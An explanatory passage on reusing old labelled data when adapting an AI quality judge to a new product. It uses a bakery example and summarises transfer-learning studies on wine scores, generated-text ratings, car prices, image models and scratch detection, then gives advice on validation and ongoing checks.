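When a bakery retrains the judge, it can use the new baguette labels alone or combine them with its old sourdough labels. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Optimal Transfer Learning for Kernel-based Nonparametric Regression*, combine old and new data in two steps. They fit one model to all the data. Then they fit a second model to the first model's errors on the new product and add the two predictions.

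In the invented baguette example, suppose sourdoughs outnumber baguettes by so much that the first model still scores like the sourdough judge. It gives the mild, crisp baguette A too few points and the sour, soft baguette B too many. With enough such examples, the second model can learn to add points for crispness, if someone has measured it, and subtract points for acidity.

Wang and colleagues tried this on the vinho verde data. They used up to 1,500 white wines and 100, 200 or 300 scored red wines to predict the scores of the remaining red wines from alcohol, sulphates and volatile acidity, and repeated each test 100 times. The two-step method predicted better than a model trained only on the scored red wines, and adding more white wines reduced its errors further. Pooling the red and white wines without the second step gave much larger errors.

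In the earlier wine test, where white wines also improved the predictions for red ones, Cai and Pu used 4,898 white wines and 100 to 400 scored red ones. Their method limits how far the white wines can change the result. Suppose the estimated score from the red wines alone is 5.5, give or take 0.4. If the estimate from the white wines, corrected for the difference in colour, is 5.7, the method uses 5.7. If it is 6.5, the method uses 5.9, the top of the range. The white wines contributed less as the number of scored red wines grew.

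The two studies support each other less than they seem to, because they use the same wines and Wang and colleagues largely copied the earlier set-up. Both used very few of the available measurements (Cai and Pu used only alcohol), so a better model trained on red wines alone might have gained less from the white ones.

Old labels were less useful in an older experiment with text. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2017), in *Referenceless Quality Estimation for Natural Language Generation*, trained a small neural network to predict how people would rate computer-written sentences about restaurants and hotels. They treated hotels as a new subject in one test and the output of one writing program as new in another. Each test used 200 ratings of the new material, half for training and half for deciding when to stop training. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual ratings.

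| New material | New ratings only | Old ratings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 0.147 | 0.162 | 0.170 |
| Hotels, with artificial errors added | 0.264 | 0.162 | 0.247 |
| New writing program | 0.341 | 0.097 | 0.174 |
| New writing program, with artificial errors added | 0.390 | 0.247 | 0.370 |

The 200 hotel ratings were almost as useful as more than 1,500 ratings of sentences about restaurants. For the new writing program, adding the old ratings to the new ones roughly halved the correlation. Dušek and colleagues made the artificial errors by removing, repeating or replacing words in sentences, and they lowered the rating by about a point for each change. A bakery could try something similar by leaving a good baguette in a plastic bag overnight and lowering its rating, if an expert confirms how many points to take off.

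Even the best of these correlations is low, and most of the networks predicted the ratings no better than always giving the average. Inconsistent raters can explain only part of the poor results. The raters' agreement was 0.45, and if that figure is for single raters, the highest correlation a network could reach with three combined ratings is about 0.84. The study is mainly of historical interest because the networks started from random weights. A current pretrained model would probably do much better with the same 200 ratings.

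### When old data harm

Old data are most likely to do harm when they far outnumber the new labels and follow a different rule, which the new labels are too few to correct. Wang and colleagues give an example from used-car prices. They treated each of nine brands in turn as the new product and trained models on half of its cars. They then compared the errors with and without the cars of the other eight brands in the training data.

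| New brand | Its own cars only | All other brands added | Other brands chosen by the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 0.156 | 0.115 | 0.121 |
| Audi | 0.733 | 0.540 | 0.536 |
| Ford | 0.062 | 0.071 | 0.060 |
| Hyundai | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| Vauxhall | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.033 |

Adding all the other brands reduced the error by about a quarter for Toyota and Audi but increased it by 14% for Ford, 18% for Vauxhall and 25% for Hyundai. The reported standard errors are large, so the result for any single brand is uncertain.

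The method in the last column automatically selects which brands to use. A bakery with labels for sourdough, rye, brioche and ciabatta could apply it by splitting its baguette labels in two. It would use one half to rank the other breads by how closely their rules match the baguette rule, and then build a series of models, starting with baguettes alone and adding one bread at a time. It would use the other half to choose the best model or a mixture of two. Because one of the models uses only baguettes, the method can leave out old data that would make the result worse. For all nine car brands, the method had a lower error than a model built from that brand's cars alone.

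Published label counts for such methods can leave out the labels used to choose settings. In *WhiteCon*, Sim and Kim (2026) adapt image models using labels for 5% of the new training images. In one test, they trained a model to estimate the angle of women's heads and adapted it to men with 50 labelled images. R² was 0.87, compared with 0.79 for ordinary training on the same labels and 0.94 for a model with all 1,000 labels. But they used another 100 labelled images of men to choose the settings, making 150 in total. The benefit also varied with the original training data. When they trained a model on simple computer renderings and adapted it to estimate an object's position in real photographs, R² was 0.61 with their method, −0.03 with ordinary training and 0.98 with all the labels.

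If faults on the new product are too rare to collect, artificial ones may help. Güğül, Levi and Acar (2026), in *Accelerating New Product Introduction for Visual Quality Inspection*, trained an image generator on four real scratches and used it to add similar scratches to photographs of 20 sound items of a new product. The 150 resulting images raised a detector's average precision on real scratches from 78.8% to 83.3%. When the researchers had no scratched items of the new product and copied scratches from an older one, average precision rose from 65.0% to 85.1%. These figures aren't comparable with those for the shampoo bottles, because a detection counted even if its box overlapped the true one by only 1%. The researchers work for a company that sells inspection software, and their data are private. The method suits scratches because a scratch is a fault on both products, but it could not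 have taught the sourdough judge that baguettes should be less sour.

### Validation for each product

After repairing its judge, a bakery should compare the repaired judge with the unrepaired one and with a simple model trained only on the baguette labels, using baguettes not used in the repair. With 100 graded baguettes, it could use 50 for the repair and 50 for this test. If the baguette-only model does as well as the repaired judge, the bakery can drop the sourdough data, which removes one source of hidden errors.

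Food manufacturers already have procedures for validating equipment. Muriki argues in *Trust, but verify* that AI inspection systems are reaching production lines faster than the protocols for validating them, and that a system that does the job of a critical control point needs to be validated like one. A critical control point is a step where food producers must control a safety hazard, such as pasteurisation or metal detection. Factories test metal detectors by running metal pieces of known size through them with the product. They repeat the test for each product because wet or salty food disturbs the signal, so settings that work for crackers may fail for cheese.

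A bakery can reasonably accept a smaller test than a factory that uses AI to find broken glass, because a soft baguette isn't a safety hazard. But the bakery has the same reason to test each product separately, so a judge that passes its test on baguettes needs another test before it grades brioche.

The judge also needs checks after launch. Suppose an expert grades ten random baguettes a week without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the bakery investigates whenever the judge has made six or more pass/fail errors in the last 50. A judge that errs 5% of the time would make that many errors in about 4% of sets of 50, while a judge that errs 20% of the time would do so in about 95%. But a full set takes five weeks, so a bakery that wants a faster warning has to pay for more tastings.

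These samples must include baguettes that the judge rejected. If the expert tastes only those that passed, the bakery won't discover the good baguettes that the judge rejected.

When a supplier updates the model behind the judge, the bakery can run the new version on its stored photographs and compare the results with the experts' old verdicts within minutes. If the bakery changes its flour or oven, it needs to bake new baguettes and hold another tasting, because the stored photographs show the old bread.
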